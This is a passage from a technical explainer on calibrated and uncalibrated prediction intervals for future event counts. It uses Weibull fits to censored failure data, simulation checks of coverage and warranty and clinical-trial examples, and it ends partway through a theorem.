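# Calibrated and uncalibrated prediction intervals for cumulative event counts

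## Predicting how many more events will occur

A cumulative event count is the number of events that have occurred in a group by a given date, such as failures in a fleet of machines or relapses among patients in a trial. People often need to predict how much the count will rise by a later date. A manufacturer has to set aside money for warranty claims, and an airline has to order spare parts before the installed ones fail. Statisticians schedule the analyses of a clinical trial by the number of events they expect to have seen, because the trial's statistical information depends mainly on the number of events and only indirectly on the number of patients.

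A single number is a poor answer to the question of how many more events will occur, so forecasters add a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true number at a stated rate, such as 95%, called the nominal level. An uncalibrated interval is computed as if the estimates behind the forecast were exact. To make a calibrated interval, the forecaster starts from the model and arithmetic of an uncalibrated one and adjusts the limits, usually by computer simulation, so that the interval contains the true number about as often as the nominal level requires.

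The standard example comes from Escobar and Meeker (1999), in *Statistical prediction based on censored life data*. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed it with newer methods in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*. In one month, 10,000 units of a product called Product A entered service, and 80 of them failed over the next 48 months, at recorded times. Management then wanted an interval for the future count, which is the number of failures among the other 9,920 units during the next 12 months. The cumulative count at 60 months is the future count plus the first 80 failures.

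The forecast covers the same units that supplied the data, which Escobar and Meeker call within-sample prediction. A customer who buys a new unit and wants an interval for its life needs new-sample prediction, because that unit contributed nothing to the data. This difference determines whether the simplest interval improves as the data grow.

### Units that have not failed yet

Of the 10,000 units of Product A, 80 failed within 48 months and 9,920 were still working. The survivors' failure times are unknown, except that they are longer than 48 months. Statisticians call these units right-censored because their failure times lie somewhere to the right of 48 on the time axis. Dropping them from the analysis would leave only the 80 failures and make a reliable product look very unreliable. Entering 48 months as their lifetime would count 9,920 working units as failures. The correct analysis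 uses 48 months as a lower limit on each survivor's lifetime.

Observation of Product A stopped at a set time, as is usual, so the number of failures by then was a matter of chance. Another 10,000 units of the same design might easily have produced 70 or 95 failures in 48 months. A test can also stop once a set number of units has failed, however long that takes, but NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, describes this as rare.

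### Fitting a lifetime distribution

To forecast month 60 from 48 months of data, the forecaster needs a curve that continues past month 48. The usual choice is a lifetime distribution F(t), the probability that a new unit fails by age t. F(t) is also the share of the whole population that fails by that age, so F(60) − F(48) is the share that fails between months 48 and 60.

Tian and colleagues used the Weibull distribution, which has the formula

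F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β].

The shape β determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls if β is below 1, as when a few defective units fail early and leave a sound population behind. It is constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1, as when parts wear out. The scale η, or characteristic life, is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. In an example from NIST's chapter, automotive fuel pumps have a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours of use. A driver who runs the pump 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, and F(4,000) is 0.298, so about 30% of the pumps fail by then.

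The forecaster does not know the shape and scale for Product A in advance and estimates them by maximum likelihood. NIST's *Maximum Likelihood* loosely defines the likelihood as the probability of obtaining the data at hand under the chosen model, and the estimates are the parameter values that make it as large as possible. The method also handles censored units. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, ten units fail at times between 54 and 386 hours and ten more are still running when the test stops at 500 hours. Each failure contributes the density f(t), the relative chance of a failure at age t. Each survivor contributes 1 − F(500), the chance of lasting beyond 500 hours. The likelihood is the product of these twenty terms, and a computer searches for its maximum.

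Product A's likelihood multiplies 80 densities by 9,920 factors of 1 − F(48). It is largest at a shape of 1.518 and a scale of 1,152 months. The number of failures, 80 in 10,000, determines the fitted F(48) of 0.0080, and their timing within the 48 months determines the shape. With this shape, about 28 of the 80 failures should fall in the first two years and about 52 in the next two.

The scale of 1,152 months (96 years) is chosen to fit the curve near month 48, and the forecast extends the curve only 12 months past that point. The scale should not be read as a forecast that 63% of the units will fail within 96 years, because the data cover only the first 48 months, when fewer than 1% of the units failed.

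### The chance that a survivor fails

F(60) − F(48) is the chance that a brand-new unit will last 48 months and then fail in the following 12. The units in the forecast are no longer new, and they have already lasted 48 months. Their chance is the conditional probability

p = [F(60) − F(48)] / [1 − F(48)],

in which the division by 1 − F(48) removes the units that have already failed. With the fitted curve, F(60) is 0.01121 and F(48) is 0.00800, so p is 0.00321 / 0.99200, or 0.00323.

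The division changes very little for Product A because so few units have failed, but it changes a good deal for an older population. In NIST's fuel pump example, about 7.4% of all pumps fail in the sixth year. Only 70% are still working when that year begins, so a pump that has lasted that long has a 10.5% chance of failing during the year.

### From one chance to a distribution of counts

Each of the 9,920 survivors of Product A has the same chance p of failing in the window, because they are all the same age and the model gives them the same lifetime distribution. If they also fail independently, the future count has a binomial distribution with 9,920 trials and probability p, like the number of heads in 9,920 tosses of a very lopsided coin.

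In most real fleets, units enter service on different dates, as did the aircraft engines whose bearing cages Tian and colleagues also analyze. Six cages had failed by the time the data were frozen, 1,697 were still running, and management wanted to know how many would fail in the next year, at 300 hours of flying per aircraft. Over that year, an engine with 200 hours will reach 500, and one with 1,500 will reach 1,800. If the failure rate rises with age, the older engine's cage is more likely to fail. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) therefore measures each unit's age in operating time, such as days in service, and calculates each surviving unit's chance of failure from its current age.

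The future count is then a sum of independent events with unequal probabilities, so it follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. For example, if three units have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that none fails is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. Exactly one failure can happen in three ways, with a total probability of 0.398. Two failures have probability 0.092 and three have 0.006. With 1,697 units there are too many combinations to list, so software uses faster exact algorithms or approximations. The mean of the distribution is the sum of the units' probabilities. Its spread is slightly smaller than that of a binomial distribution with the same number of units and the same mean, though for rare events the two are almost the same. Giving each unit the right probability for its age is the most important step.

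Patients also enter a clinical trial on different dates. Ratti, Perlino and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, applied the Poisson-binomial model to a childhood leukaemia trial that randomised 809 children. An event was resistance to treatment, relapse, death or a second cancer. On 1 June 2017, after enrolment had closed, 164 children had had an event, and the forecast covered the other 645. Each patient's chance of an event depends on the time since they entered the trial and can also depend on characteristics such as the treatment received. If patients can drop out, the relevant chance is that of having an event within the forecast window and before being lost to follow-up. No child in this trial was lost, and 62 more had events by 1 June 2021.

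### The uncalibrated interval

For Product A, with every unit the same age, the uncalibrated interval takes four steps.

1. Fit the Weibull distribution to the 80 failure times and the 9,920 censored units. This gives a shape of 1.518 and a scale of 1,152 months.
2. Compute the chance that a survivor fails in the next 12 months. This gives p = 0.00323.
3. Take the future count to be binomial with 9,920 trials and exactly this p. The expected number of failures is 9,920 × 0.00323, or about 32, with a standard deviation of about 5.7.
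4. Read the limits off this binomial distribution. The 95% upper bound is the smallest number that the count stays at or below with probability of at least 95%. The 95% lower bound is the largest number that the count reaches or exceeds with probability of at least 95%.

Tian and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 23 and an upper bound of 42 additional failures, for a cumulative count of 103 to 122 by month 60.

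Each 95% bound allows a 5% chance of a miss on its own side, so the bounds 23 and 42 together form a 90% interval, not a 95% one. Similarly, the 90% bounds, 25 and 39, form an 80% interval. Because counts are whole numbers, the chance of a miss on each side cannot be exactly 5%. Under the fitted binomial distribution, the count has about a 4% chance of falling below 23 and about a 4% chance of going above 42.

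Allowing a higher chance of missing on one side than on the other sometimes gives a shorter interval. Tian and colleagues prefer equal tails because each limit then still works as a separate bound, and many users care about only one of them, such as someone who stocks spare parts and worries about the upper bound.

The forecast is also higher than the past average. Eighty failures in four years is 20 a year, which is below the lower bound. The fitted shape is above 1, so failures become more frequent as the units age. The fitted curve gives about 28 failures in the fourth year and 32 in the fifth.

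### Chance and estimation error

Even if the true shape and scale of Product A's lifetimes were known to be exactly 1.518 and 1,152, the number of failures in the next 12 months would still be uncertain, because those values do not determine whether each of the 9,920 units will fail. This chance in the future events accounts for the standard deviation of 5.7 failures. If it were the only source of uncertainty, the interval from 23 to 42 would be correct.

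The shape and scale are estimates from 80 failures, and another 10,000 units of the same design would have given somewhat different ones. The standard error of the shape is roughly 0.17. Weibull curves with shapes of 1.35 and 1.69 can both match the fitted curve's 80 failures at month 48, but the first gives an expected 28 failures in the next year and the second gives 36. The height of the curve at month 48 is also uncertain. Together, these estimation errors typically shift the expected number of failures by five to six, about as much as the count itself varies by chance.

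The four steps do not allow for this. Step 3 uses the estimate of p as if it were the true value, so the result is called a plug-in, naive or estimative interval. Ratti and colleagues say that it treats the fitted parameters "as known". In their teaching notes on reliability, Meeker, Escobar and Freels (2017) describe naive intervals for a single lifetime as generally too narrow. For future counts, unlike for a single lifetime, the shortfall in coverage does not go away as the number of units grows. Methods that allow for both errors give wider limits for Product A.

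The two kinds of error also explain how a prediction interval differs from a confidence interval. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true p. It reflects only estimation error, so it shrinks towards a single point as the data increase. Multiplying its limits by 9,920 gives a confidence interval for the expected number of failures, which is also fixed. A prediction interval is for the number that will occur, so it must allow for chance however much data there is. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the name to a 1953 paper by Frank Proschan, who preferred it because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters. Unlike a confidence interval, the uncalibrated interval allows for chance but not for estimation error.

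### Counts at several dates

Forecasters usually predict event counts for more than one date. Ratti and colleagues computed intervals for the number of further events at each half-year from the summer of 2017 to the summer of 2021, eight in all, and a manufacturer would probably want a forecast of Product A's failures for each quarter. The natural way to show such a forecast is to plot the running total as a curve with an interval at every date. Readers tend to see these intervals as a band around the curve.

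The running totals at successive dates share events, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A unit of Product A that fails in month 50 is counted in the total at month 54 and in every later total. The fitted curve predicts about 16 further failures by month 54 and 32 by month 60, so about half of the later total should already have occurred by the earlier date. Chance alone gives the two counts a correlation of about 0.7. If failures run high in the first six months, the total for the year will probably be high as well.

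Estimation error makes the forecast errors at different dates even more strongly correlated, because all the forecasts come from one fitted curve. If the true shape were 1.69 instead of 1.518, with the same number of failures at month 48, the forecast would be too low by about 2 failures at month 54, 4 at month 60 and 11 at month 72. Working with the new failures in each period would remove the shared events but not this error.

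Separate 95% intervals for each date give a weaker guarantee than a 95% band for the whole curve. Suppose that each of eight intervals contains its own count with probability 95%. If the misses were independent, all eight intervals would contain their counts with probability 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. Because the counts rise and fall together, the misses tend to occur in the same forecasts, so the true probability is higher than 66% but still below 95%. A forecaster who wants 95% coverage for the entire curve has to use a wider interval at each date.

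## What coverage means and how simulation measures it

The nominal level of an interval is a claimed probability, and its meaning depends on what is still uncertain. Once a forecaster has computed the bounds 23 and 42 for Product A, only the number of units that will fail in the next 12 months is uncertain. Four years earlier, before the 10,000 units entered service, the first 80 failures were also uncertain, and so were the bounds that the forecaster would compute from them. Each of these two points in time gives a different definition of coverage.

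### Conditional coverage and coverage

Let D be the past data, L(D) and U(D) the limits that a method computes from them, Y the future count, and θ the true parameters of the model, which for Product A are the true Weibull shape and scale. Conditional coverage is the probability that the future count falls between limits that the forecaster has already computed:

C(D; θ) = Pr[L(D) ≤ Y ≤ U(D) | D; θ].

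For the 90% interval from 23 to 42, the conditional coverage is about 92% if the true parameters equal the estimates. If the true shape is either 1.35 or 1.69, it drops to about 85%. The forecaster cannot tell which figure applies, because nobody can calculate conditional coverage while θ is unknown (Kann, 2020, *Statistical Failure Prediction with an Account for Prior Information*).

Coverage is the average of the conditional coverage over all the data sets that the same process could have produced:

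c(θ) = E[C(D; θ)] = Pr[L(D) ≤ Y ≤ U(D); θ].

Suppose a thousand manufacturers each have 10,000 units of the same design. Each one records its own failures for 48 months, computes an interval for the number of failures in the next 12 months, and then counts them. Coverage is the long-run share of manufacturers whose count falls inside their own interval.

Statisticians compare methods by coverage. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2022), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, explain that conditional coverage is a random variable because it changes with the data, while coverage is a fixed property of the method. For a given θ, two methods therefore have a definite ranking by coverage, but their ranking by conditional coverage might reverse with the next data set. A coverage of 95% describes the method over many uses, and any one interval may have much lower conditional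 coverage without the forecaster knowing.

### Exact methods and asymptotically correct ones

A method is exact if its coverage equals the nominal level for every possible θ. It is conservative if its coverage is never below the nominal level, and asymptotically correct if its coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. Tian and colleagues warn in their 2021 review that some authors, especially in nonparametric statistics, use "exact" to mean "conservative".

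Exact methods do exist for some problems. Suppose that a laboratory has n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread and wants a 95% interval for the next measurement. The limits are

x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ and s are the sample mean and standard deviation and t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten measurements, the limits lie 2.37 sample standard deviations from the mean, against 1.96 for an interval that treats x̄ and s as the truth. The coverage is exactly 95% for ten measurements or ten thousand. The reason is that the distance between the new measurement and x̄, divided by s·√(1 + 1/n), follows the same t distribution whatever the true mean and spread are. Statisticians call a quantity with this property pivotal.

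Forecasters of event counts lack such a quantity. Pivotal quantities are available for the Weibull distribution when every unit's failure time is known, but Kann notes that they stop being pivotal under the kinds of censoring common in field data. Tian and colleagues (2020) explain that when observation stops at a set date, the distribution of the would-be pivotal quantity depends on the unknown probability that a unit fails before that date. The realistic aim for future counts is therefore usually asymptotic correctness.

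### The effect of whole numbers

Because counts are whole numbers, a prediction bound may not have exactly the intended coverage even if the forecaster knows the true parameters. Suppose a future count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of events that occur independently at a given average rate, with a known mean of 3. An upper bound of 5 has 91.6% coverage and an upper bound of 6 has 96.6%, so no whole-number bound has exactly 95% coverage. The rule that gave 42 for Product A gives 6 here.

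The excess can be larger for a two-sided interval. A 95% interval with equal tails allows at most a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side. The upper limit then has to be 7, and the lower limit has to be 0 because a lower limit of 1 has a 5% chance of a miss. The interval from 0 to 7 has 98.8% coverage, although the example has no estimation error.

The steps in coverage shrink as the counts grow. Near the 95% point, moving an upper bound by one event changes the coverage by about 5 percentage points when the mean is 3, about 2 points when it is 32 and about 0.6 points when it is 300. In a large population, the binomial distribution of the future count is close to a continuous normal curve, which is why Tian and colleagues can speak of asymptotic correctness for counts.

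When the mean is unknown, the bound changes with the data, and the coverage is an average over the possible bounds. This average may equal 95% for some true means, but it generally rises and falls as the true mean changes. Coverage of 96% or 97% in a test with small counts is therefore not a sign of a faulty method. However, *Coverage Properties of Weibull Prediction Interval Procedures* (Meng, 2019) reports exceptional cases in which the discreteness of the count makes even a calibrated procedure perform poorly.

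### Misses above and misses below

Two prediction intervals can have the same coverage but miss on each side at different rates. Suppose the event count falls above one 90% interval in 5% of cases and below it in 5%, and above another in 9% and below it in 1%. Both have exactly 90% coverage, because the second interval's extra misses above offset its fewer misses below. But a depot manager who stocks spare parts up to the upper limit will run out in 5% of cases with the first interval and 9% with the second.

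Such imbalances are common, because many errors push a forecast in one direction. Kann studies products whose manufacturer learns of failures only after a delay. Some units that have failed by the forecast date still appear to be working, so the product looks more reliable than it is and the forecast is too low. Misses then fall mostly above the upper limit, so Kann tests only the upper bound.

A careful test therefore measures the coverage of each bound separately. For a 95% interval with equal tails, each bound's coverage should be about 97.5%. To make the tails equal, Tian and colleagues (2022) adjust the two bounds separately and then join them into an interval.

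### The simulation recipe

The coverage formula contains θ, which nobody knows for a real product. In a simulation, the tester chooses θ and so knows its true value. Tian and colleagues (2020) and Kann follow nearly the same steps.

1. Choose the true parameters, the number of units, the date of the forecast and the later date that the forecast is for.
2. Draw a lifetime for every unit from the true distribution. Keep the lifetimes that end before the date of the forecast, and censor the others at that date.
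3. Fit the model to these simulated data and compute the interval, as a forecaster who did not know θ would do.
4. Calculate the conditional coverage of that interval: the probability, under the true parameters, that the number of further failures among the surviving units lies within its limits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times, and average the N conditional coverages.

Step 4 is possible only in a simulation, where the true chances of failure are known. The future count has a binomial distribution, as in the Product A forecast, or a Poisson-binomial one if the units differ in age. The program uses the true chances of failure to calculate the probability of each count from the lower limit to the upper one, and adds them up. To test each bound separately, it records a probability for each side. Tian and colleagues repeat the cycle 5,000 times for each set of true parameters, and Kann repeats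 it 10,000 times.

### Five runs by hand

The procedure is easiest to follow with a one-parameter model. Suppose that events occur at a constant average rate and that the past and future windows are equally long, with 80 events expected in each. The past count X and the future count Y are then independent Poisson variables, both with mean 80. Tian and colleagues' 2021 review covers the general problem, in which the windows can differ in length. The forecaster sees only X and does not know the true mean. The natural estimate of the expected future count is X, so the uncalibrated 95% interval contains the central 95% of a Poisson distribution with mean X.

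Suppose the first run produces 60 past events. The central 95% of a Poisson distribution with mean 60 runs from 45 to 76. But the true mean is 80, and a Poisson count with that mean has a 35.4% probability of being 76 or lower and is almost never below 45. The interval's conditional coverage is therefore about 35%, although the forecaster believes it is 95%.

The table gives the same calculation for five possible past counts.

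| Past count | Uncalibrated 95% interval | Chance of a miss below | Chance of a miss above | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 to 76 | 0.0% | 64.6% | 35% |
| 71 | 55 to 88 | 0.1% | 17.0% | 83% |
| 80 | 63 to 98 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 96% |
| 89 | 71 to 108 | 14.3% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 100 | 81 to 120 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47% |

When the past count equals its expected value of 80, the interval's coverage matches its nominal level. Counts of 71 and 89 are each about one standard deviation from 80, and deviations of that size are common, but either one lowers coverage by more than nine percentage points. A past count of 100 lowers coverage less than a count of 60, although both are 20 events from the expected value, because the interval widens as the estimated mean rises.

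These five runs are not equally likely, so their simple average is not meaningful. A past count of 60 or fewer occurs in only about one run in 84. Both very low and very high counts produce intervals with conditional coverage below 50%, and together these intervals make up nearly one run in twenty.

This model does not need a simulation because its past data contain only one random number. Averaging the conditional coverage over all possible past counts, weighted by their probabilities, gives a coverage of about 85%. A normal approximation, which treats the counts as continuous, gives 83%. The future count lies above the interval in 8.3% of cases and below it in 7.1%, compared with the nominal 2.5% on each side. Coverage falls about ten points short of the nominal 95% because the interval treats the past count as the true mean. Meeker (2000), in *Weibull Prediction Intervals for a Future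 Number of Failures*, also evaluates exact coverage probabilities for approximate prediction intervals for a future number of failures. When a model has two unknown parameters and the data contain dozens of failure times, summing over all possible data sets is usually infeasible, so simulation is used instead.

### Averaging probabilities or counting hits

The program can also carry out step 4 by drawing one future count in each run and reporting the share of runs in which that count lies inside the interval. This share estimates the same coverage as the average of the conditional coverages, but it is noisier.

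Consider a run with 71 past events. Its conditional coverage is 83%, and the averaging method enters 0.83 into the total. The hit-or-miss method enters either 1 or 0, depending on one further random draw. The extra draw adds no information about the interval, because the program could have calculated the probability. In terms of variances,

variance of a hit = variance of C + average of C(1 − C),

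where C is the conditional coverage of a run. The left-hand side equals c(1 − c), with c the coverage. Averaging leaves only the variance of C and removes the other term.

For the constant-rate example, the variance of a hit-or-miss run, c(1 − c), is about 0.131, of which 0.022 comes from the variance of C and 0.109 from the extra draw. Averaging removes the second part, five-sixths of the total, so 1,000 averaged runs are as precise as about 6,000 hit-or-miss runs.

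As a middle course, some programs draw several future outcomes in each run. Lecture code from the University of Toronto does this for the lifetimes of individual units, not for counts. Each of its 10,000 runs fits a model to 200 units, draws a second set of units and records the share of them that fall inside their intervals. Drawing k future outcomes per run divides the second term of the formula by k. This helps when the probability in step 4 has no convenient formula, for instance because patients can drop out in complicated ways.

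Hit-or-miss runs have one advantage, which is that their error is simple to work out. Each run is a coin toss with probability c of a hit, so the standard error of the estimated coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/N).

If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulation runs, 0.3 points with 5,000 and 0.2 points with 10,000. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the truth. With 1,000 runs, a method with exactly 95% coverage can easily produce an estimate of 94% or 96%, so a difference of that size is not evidence of a fault. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 47,500 runs.

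Noise grows as coverage moves away from 100%. In the constant-rate example, where coverage is 85%, the standard error at N = 1,000 is 1.1 points for hit-or-miss runs and 0.5 points for averaged runs. The standard error for averaged runs can't be calculated from c alone, but the program can calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the N conditional coverages by √N.

A simulation can estimate the difference in coverage between two methods more precisely than the coverage of either one. Tian and colleagues compute the bounds of all their methods from the same simulated data sets, so the methods tend to miss on the same ones, and much of the noise cancels out of the difference in coverage.

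### Simulation inside a simulation

An uncalibrated interval needs one model fit per simulation run. Most calibrated intervals also rely on simulation, so testing them requires a second simulation loop inside each run.

In each run of the outer loop, the program draws a past data set from the true parameters and fits the model to estimate them. The inner loop then simulates B new data sets from these estimates and refits the model to each, and the program uses the B sets of refitted parameters to set the limits. The program uses the true parameters again only in step 4, to calculate the conditional coverage. If the inner loop drew its data from the true parameters, the limits would depend on information that no forecaster has, and the test would make the method look better than it is.

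The number of simulated data sets is the product of the sizes of the two loops. Tian and colleagues used N = 5,000 and B = 5,000, which makes 25 million data sets for one combination of true parameters and forecast length. They tried 120 combinations. If a computer needed a thousandth of a second to fit one Weibull distribution, it would take about seven hours for one combination and up to five weeks for all of them. The outer runs are independent, so many processors can share the work.

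A small N only makes the estimated coverage noisy, whereas a small B changes the method, because the limits then vary randomly from one calculation to the next, even for the same past data. A forecaster who plans to use 500 inner simulations should test the interval with 500, since a test with 5,000 would measure the coverage of an interval whose limits vary less.

### Which true parameters to try

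A coverage estimate from simulation applies only to the parameter values θ used to simulate the data. A method's coverage can be close to 95% for one θ and far below it for another, and since the real θ is unknown, the test has to include a range of values.

In their 2020 study, Tian and colleagues varied the share of units that fail before the forecast (5%, 10% or 20%), the expected number of those failures (5 to 45), the share of all units that fail within the forecast window (10% or 20%) and the Weibull shape (0.5 to 4). They fixed the scale at 1, which doesn't limit the results because the scale only sets the unit of time.

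Kann also starts with the quantities that matter to a forecaster and calculates the dates from them. Suppose the test should have 10 expected failures before the forecast, equal to 1% of the population, and 10 more by a later date. The population must then be 1,000 units. The forecast date is the age by which 1% of units fail, and the later date is the age by which 2% fail. With a shape and scale of 1, these ages are 0.01005 and 0.0202. Choosing the dates directly would make it hard to see whether a change in coverage came from the number of events, the degree of censoring or the length of the forecast.

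The range of simulated conditions has to include the forecaster's own. A study whose smallest expected number of events was 25 would be no guide to the bearing-cage forecast, which rests on six failures. To check one particular forecast, a forecaster can treat the fitted parameters as the true values, then repeat the simulation with other values that fit the data about as well. For Product A, that would mean using a shape of 1.518, then 1.35 and 1.69.

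### Runs with too few events

Some simulated data sets contain too few events to fit a model. A Weibull distribution has two parameters, and one failure cannot determine both. Tian and colleagues excluded every data set with fewer than two failures. With 5 expected failures, the chance of such a data set was between 2.7% and 3.7%, depending on the share of units that fail before the forecast. With 15 or more expected failures, it was zero to three decimal places.

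Excluding runs with fewer than two failures means that the simulation measures coverage only among forecasters who saw at least two. Suppose that a method has 95% coverage in the remaining runs and that the tester excluded 3.7% of runs. If the tester counted every excluded run as a miss, the coverage would be 91.5%. If the forecaster in those runs instead gave the safest possible interval, from zero to all surviving units, every one of them would be a hit and the coverage would be 95.2%. At 5 expected events, the treatment of runs that produced no interval can therefore change the coverage by almost four points, so a simulation report should state the rule and the share of runs it affected.

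The constant-rate model has the same problem at zero events. If the expected count is 3 in each window, there is a 5% chance of no past events, and the estimated rate is then zero. The uncalibrated interval runs from 0 to 0 and has a conditional coverage of 5%. The 2021 review by Tian and colleagues describes one remedy, from Krishnamoorthy and Peng, which replaces a past count of zero with 0.5. Dropping these runs from a simulation would exclude the uncalibrated method's worst failures.

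### The number of units at risk

In the outer loop, the number of past events has to vary from run to run, and the number of units still at risk varies with it. For Product A, the change in the number at risk is trivial, but the change in the number of failures is a major source of estimation error, and holding it fixed would give the wrong coverage. In the constant-rate example, if the tester kept only runs with exactly 80 past events, every run would give the interval from 63 to 98 and a conditional coverage of 96%. The uncalibrated interval would then appear to have 96% coverage, when its real coverage is 85%.

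In smaller populations, variation in the number of units still at risk can be enough to change the upper limit on the future count noticeably between runs. One of Kann's designs has 67 units, of which 20 are expected to fail before the forecast. The number of survivors averages 47, with a standard deviation of almost 4.

The inner loop is different because a forecaster who simulates new data sets already knows how many units are at risk. Ratti and colleagues keep every patient's status the same in each simulated data set. In the leukaemia trial, the 164 children who had had an event have one again, at a newly drawn time, and the other 645 are still at risk. Ratti and colleagues argue that if the statuses varied, the forecast would average over groups of patients other than the one in the trial.

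Their argument holds for the group the forecast covers, but fixing the statuses also fixes the number of past events at 164, which removes much of the uncertainty about the overall event rate. In a constant-rate model with few events among many patients, the refitted rates would be almost identical, so the resulting interval would hardly differ from the uncalibrated one. Two of the methods that Tian and colleagues studied in 2020 avoid this problem by letting the number of events vary when they simulate and refit, then applying the refitted chances of failure to the real number of survivors, which is 9,920 for Product A.

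### The simulated world and the real one

The basic simulation draws lifetimes from a Weibull distribution and then fits a Weibull distribution to them, so the distribution family is correct and only the parameter values are uncertain. Every unit also follows the same distribution, fails independently of the others and has its failure recorded on time. A method with poor coverage under these conditions is unlikely to do better in practice, so a poor result is strong evidence against it. Good coverage is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because the simulation includes only the errors that the tester built into it.

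A method can have 95% coverage in simulation and still give a badly wrong interval for a real fleet, because the fleet may differ from the simulated one. Between 1996 and 2000, Firestone tires on Ford Explorers failed at unusually high rates. Tian and colleagues recount that the problems first arose in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait because of the heat. A simulation that drew every tire's lifetime from one distribution would leave out the difference between hot and cool countries.

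Simulations can include some of these departures. Kann draws a reporting delay for each failure as well as a lifetime, and leaves out of the forecast data any failure that the manufacturer would not yet have heard of. The true future count still depends on all the failures, reported or not, so the test measures how the delay affects coverage. Ratti and colleagues let patients enter their simulated trials over three years and make those who enrolled early more likely to be lost to follow-up. In a separate set of simulations, they draw event times from a Weibull model and fit several other models alongside the correct one, including flexible curves made of joined segments. These simulations therefore also test the choice of model, although the true distribution is always Weibull.

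## Why intervals that ignore estimation error miss too often

In the hand-worked example, with 80 events expected in each window, a nominal 95% interval covered the future count only about 83% of the time by the normal approximation, or 85% by the exact sum over whole-number counts. A larger group, with thousands of events, does not close this gap. The size of the gap depends on the ratio of the variance that estimation error adds to the forecast to the variance of the future count due to chance, and a larger group raises both variances in the same proportion.

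### A constant event rate

Suppose a group has λ events a year on average, a forecaster has watched it for t years, and the forecast covers the next h years. The past count X has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the future count Y has an independent Poisson distribution with mean λh. The forecaster estimates the rate as X/t and so predicts Xh/t future events.

The error of this forecast is Y − Xh/t. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so Y contributes λh. The estimate contributes (h/t)² × λt, which is λh × h/t. Together they give

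variance of the forecast error = λh(1 + h/t).

The uncalibrated interval allows only for λh. When the counts are large, its 95% limits lie about 1.96√(λh) on either side of the prediction, but the forecast error has a standard deviation of √(λh(1 + h/t)). The coverage is therefore about

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + h/t)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

An interval that ignores estimation error has 92% coverage when the forecast window is a quarter as long as the history, 83% when the two are equally long, and 62% when the window is four times as long. A correct interval would be √(1 + h/t) times as wide, where h is the length of the window and t is the length of the history. That makes it 12%, 41% and 124% wider in these three cases.

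Tian and colleagues give the same variance in their 2021 review and trace its use in prediction intervals to a 1982 book by Wayne Nelson. Event counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows, for example because events come in clusters. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) extends Nelson's interval to such data. If both counts have φ times the Poisson variance, both parts of the variance are φ times as large. Their ratio is still h/t, so an interval that allows for the extra variation but not for estimation error has the same shortfall as before.

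### Larger groups and longer histories

The coverage formula contains h and t but not λ, so the number of events a year doesn't affect coverage once the counts are large. The table applies the formula to forecasts for the next year.

| Events a year | History | Events expected in the history | Chance (standard deviation) | Estimation error (standard deviation) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
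|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 months | 20 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 62% |
| 80 | 1 year | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 83% |
| 8,000 | 1 year | 8,000 | 89 | 89 | 83% |
| 80 | 4 years | 320 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 80 | 12 years | 960 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 94% |

A group a hundred times as large supplies a hundred times as many past events, so the forecaster knows the rate per unit ten times as precisely. But the error in the rate now applies to a hundred times as many units, so the error in the predicted count is ten times as large. Random variation in the future count also grows tenfold, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

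The larger group gives a more precise forecast. The uncalibrated interval extends about 22% either side of the prediction when 80 events are expected, and about 2% when 8,000 are expected. Many users would be happy with 2%, but the interval still misses in one case in six, which is easy to overlook when the interval is so narrow.

A longer history helps because it adds past events without adding future ones, but it has to be much longer than the forecast window. Even with twelve years of history, coverage for a one-year forecast is a percentage point short of 95%. The calculation also assumes a constant rate over all twelve years, which few forecasters could defend.

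Adding units without adding failures barely changes the uncalibrated prediction interval. Kann simulated data like those for Product A, with 71 failures in 48 months, and assumed that the population size was not known exactly. A surviving unit's estimated chance of failing in the next year was 0.0039 with 8,202 units, 0.0032 with 10,000, and 0.0027 with 12,038. Because this chance fell as the population rose, the expected number of failures stayed at about 32, and the uncalibrated 90% limits were 23 and 42 in all three cases.

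### The general theorem

Few products have a constant failure rate, and failed units often leave the group. Tian and colleagues proved in 2020 that the uncalibrated interval has the same fault in this more realistic setting. Their Theorem 1 concerns n units that enter service together, have independent lifetimes from one distribution F(t; θ) and stay under observation until a set time t_c. The future count is the number that fail between t_c and a later time t_w. The theorem has three main conditions:

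- Some units can be expected to survive to t_c, and a survivor's chance p of failing in the window is neither 0 nor 1.
- The chance p changes smoothly with the parameters θ, and its gradient g at the true θ is not zero, so that a small error in θ generally produces an error in p.
- In large samples, the estimate of θ is approximately normal around the true value, with variance V/n.

Maximum likelihood estimates of the Weibull parameters satisfy these conditions when observation stops at a set time, as it did for Product A.

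The theorem uses the ratio

v₁ = [1 − F(t_c)] × gᵀVg / [p(1 − p)].

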